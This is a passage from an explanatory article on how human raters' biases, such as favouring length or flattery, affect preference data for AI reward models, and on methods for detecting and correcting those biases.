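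Pairwise choices between AI answers don't need a correction for how severe a rater is, because severity affects both answers and cancels out. Growing generosity over a session cancels out too. The effect of a superficial cue cancels out only if both answers have the same amount of it.

### Test questions, training and repeated items

AI developers often mix in test questions with known answers to catch careless raters. Exam boards do something similar. According to Nagl, they train graders on common scripts and later slip in scripts with known scores to see whether a grader's standards have drifted.

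Test questions with obvious answers mostly measure attention. A rater can pass them all and still prefer the longer answer in every close call. Test questions are more informative if a superficial cue favors the wrong answer, for example if the wrong answer is longer and neatly formatted. Raters who fail can then see why. But training on an answer key also teaches raters any bias the key contains, and they'll agree more closely with each other as a result.

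Repeating items tests whether each rater scores consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of the items, with at least 20 others in between. In the PRISM ratings, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges where the same person had rated both. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of the pairs (20 percent). One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

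Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no real preference about a routine greeting but must give it a score anyway. Another, more ordinary explanation is that the score may have depended on the other answers on the screen, since PRISM's participants often saw several at once.

Repeated comparisons are a poor test for shared bias, because a rater who always prefers the longer answer will be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues note that two raters can also be consistent while measuring different things, if one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Asking raters to explain their choices is not a reliable remedy, since many of Wu's participants defended answers they hadn't chosen.

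Developers can also estimate how reliable each rater is and give reliable raters more weight:

P(rater picks A) = sigmoid(reliability × (score A − score B))

Estimating raters' reliability from how often they agree with each other works well if unreliable raters are just careless. But if most raters share a bias, this method can give the biased raters higher reliability scores. Suppose nine raters favor long answers and a tenth ignores length. The tenth will disagree with the others whenever the shorter answer is slightly better, so the least biased rater may get the lowest score.

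### Filtering inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens when developers drop inconsistent raters. They used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of judgments about how harmful requests to an AI are. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports that 100 people in the United States each rated the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. Eight others had failed attention checks.

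Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Inconsistency was therefore partly systematic, so averaging across raters would not fully remove its effect.

The 18.6 percent figure is hard to reconstruct. According to the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each of 150 requests was harmful. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen requests is 11 percent of the total, but the two counts together make 28, or 18.7 percent, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. The filter also removed half the raters,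 not just a few bad ones.

The measure of inconsistency has a more serious problem. The researchers sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy. They then compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests:

inconsistency = variance within a theme / expected variance in random sets

But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. Someone who asks which household items people misuse for self-injury may want to keep a relative safe or may want a method. A rater who distinguishes carefully between such requests will give varied ratings within the theme and may look inconsistent, while one who marks everything about self-harm as dangerous will look consistent. The stricter ratings in the "consistent" half could partly reflect this habit of judging by topic.

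A separate check avoids most of this problem. The researchers considered three pairs of requests equivalent apart from wording. The same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of these comparisons. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a similar request, worded differently, at 0. This is stronger evidence of unstable judgment, although it comes from only three pairs, which one researcher had classified.

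Filtering can change a dataset's verdicts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it improves reward models. Some disagreement about harm is also legitimate, and *PluriHarms* was built to study it. A developer who keeps only the stricter half of raters may be selecting them for their values rather than the quality of their ratings.

### Rubrics and pairwise choices

A rubric breaks a judgment into separate criteria, each worth a set number of points. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with pairwise choice, using 51 lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task at three levels of quality, instructed to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in qualities such as precision and depth. The lawyers scored answers with an expert's rubric on some tasks and chose between two answers on others.

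| | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the pooled ranking with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Individual comparisons that favored the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The pooled ranking did much better than individual choices because many slight preferences in the same direction add up to a clear order. About three-quarters of the rubric comparisons on a single criterion were ties, so the criteria often didn't distinguish between the answers.

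However, the better answers were also longer. Picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. If an excellent answer had 1,500 words and a good one had 1,000, Claude aimed to expand the good one to 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. They chose the excellent answer 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent.

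The researchers divided the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remaining part, Q:

70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference for excellent answers was associated with length. The estimate is rough, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the share not associated with length runs from 6 to 57 percent. It also doesn't show that two-thirds of the preference was bias, because the extra words in either version may have contained useful analysis.

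This makes it harder to tell which of the two methods is better. Pairwise choice recovered an order almost identical to a ranking by length, so raters who simply preferred long answers would have scored very well. The rubrics may have missed real differences in quality, or they may have been less sensitive to length.

Rubrics also let someone check why an answer received its score. Nagl argues that they should remain the default in legal grading because examiners have to justify their grades. But graders using the same rubric still differ in severity, and a criterion that rewards the wrong thing misleads all of them.

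Developers can combine methods. In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), researchers working on the search service Yuanbao compared a reward model's choices with people's on 2,000 pairs of search result sets. The model's choices matched people's 68.7 percent of the time without a rubric and 79.3 percent with one. Removing the criteria that subtract points for faults lowered agreement the most, to 72.8 percent. A rubric can therefore help a model predict human choices, including any bias in them.

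### Domain experts and crowd workers

The lawyers' results suggest that professional experience doesn't stop people from being influenced by length. The influence of superficial cues isn't limited to AI answers. Nagl cites research in which exam grades rose with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

Lawyers with up to seven years of experience chose the better answer about 74 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those with at least 20 years. The better answer was almost always the longer one, so the senior lawyers may have been less swayed by length, or they may have been worse at spotting the intended differences. Only seven lawyers were in the senior group, and they also did little better than chance with the rubric.

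Crowd workers don't always reward length. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyzes about 49,000 votes from members of the public in the UK and the US, who talked to two unnamed models and chose between them. Prolific recruits such participants for paying clients, so it has an interest in showing that they judge well. The odds ratios below show how the odds of winning change when a model's side of the conversation scores one standard deviation higher on a feature:

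| Feature | All votes | After accounting for the model's general strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Flattery and agreement | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 |

An odds ratio of 1.12 raises a 50 percent chance of winning to 53 percent. More than half of the apparent reward for flattery disappeared in the second column because some weaker models were also more flattering. Verbosity was a slight disadvantage, unlike length on Chatbot Arena. Language models scored many of these features, so the "verbosity" score may partly measure padding, which people could dislike even if they like long, detailed answers. People also held whole conversations here instead of reading single replies.

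Pooling ratings can bring experts and non-experts closer together. In *Music Performance Assessment*, Passarotto, Altenmüller and Müllensiefen (2023) found that the experts' combined music ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the non-experts'. It took more non-experts to produce group ratings about as reliable as the experts'. This result doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, or whether both responded to the same superficial cue.

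None of these studies had experts and crowd workers judge the same AI answers while researchers changed only the style. Until someone runs that study, the best reason to pay for experts is that they can check the content. A pharmacist can recognize a dangerous dose in a well-formatted answer, and a layperson usually can't. But the pharmacist may be no better than a layperson at choosing between two correct answers.

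### Finding a shared bias

Since agreement can't reveal a shared bias, developers need comparisons in which they already know something about the answers. The cleanest test uses pairs that differ only in the cue, as Huo and colleagues did with louder copies of speech clips. Quality is the same on both sides, so in the Bradley-Terry formula it cancels out:

ln(share choosing the version with more of the cue / share choosing the other) = b × difference in cue

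About 200 independent comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish a true rate of 60 percent, an effect of about 0.4, from 50 percent.

Such pairs are easy to make for loudness, bold type or a model's name. They are harder to make for length, because extra words nearly always add or repeat something. Raters who notice the repetition may rate the longer answer lower, and the test will then underestimate how much they favor length in ordinary answers.

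A second test uses questions with verifiable answers. A developer can show raters one right and one wrong answer and compare how often they choose the right one when it is longer and when it is shorter. Suppose the rates are 85 and 65 percent. On the logit scale these are 1.73 and 0.62, which average 1.18. If the pairs are otherwise similar, correctness contributes about 1.18 and length adds or subtracts about 0.56.

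Calibrating raters against outcomes works only if the outcome depends on quality. Yang and colleagues considered asking lawyers which brief in a court case came from the winning side. They point out that a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic. A rater who predicted the winners well might therefore know more about judges than about briefs.

Randomized trials can test whether a cue is useful to the people who receive the answers. A developer could randomly assign users either short or long instructions for repairing a bicycle and count how many in each group get the repair right. If raters prefer the long version but its users don't repair the bicycle any better, the raters probably gave length too much credit, at least for that purpose. If more users succeed with the long version, raters had a good reason to prefer it.

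This distinction is important because a correction for length can remove real quality. Suppose that answer A is one unit longer than answer B and the two are otherwise equally good. The votes favor A by 0.4, but how much of this A deserves depends on what the extra length contains:

| What the extra length adds | A's real advantage | Error without correction | Error after removing the whole effect of length |
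|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 quality, 0.1 bias | 0.3 | 0.1 too high | 0.3 too low |
| 0.1 quality, 0.3 bias | 0.1 | 0.3 too high | 0.1 too low |

In the first case, the correction makes the comparison worse. Style control on a leaderboard runs this risk because votes alone show only the total of 0.4. An experiment that isolates the cue can estimate the biased part, and the developer can subtract only that part. The right amount to subtract may depend on the task, since an extra page may be valuable in a legal memo and useless in an answer about the capital of France.
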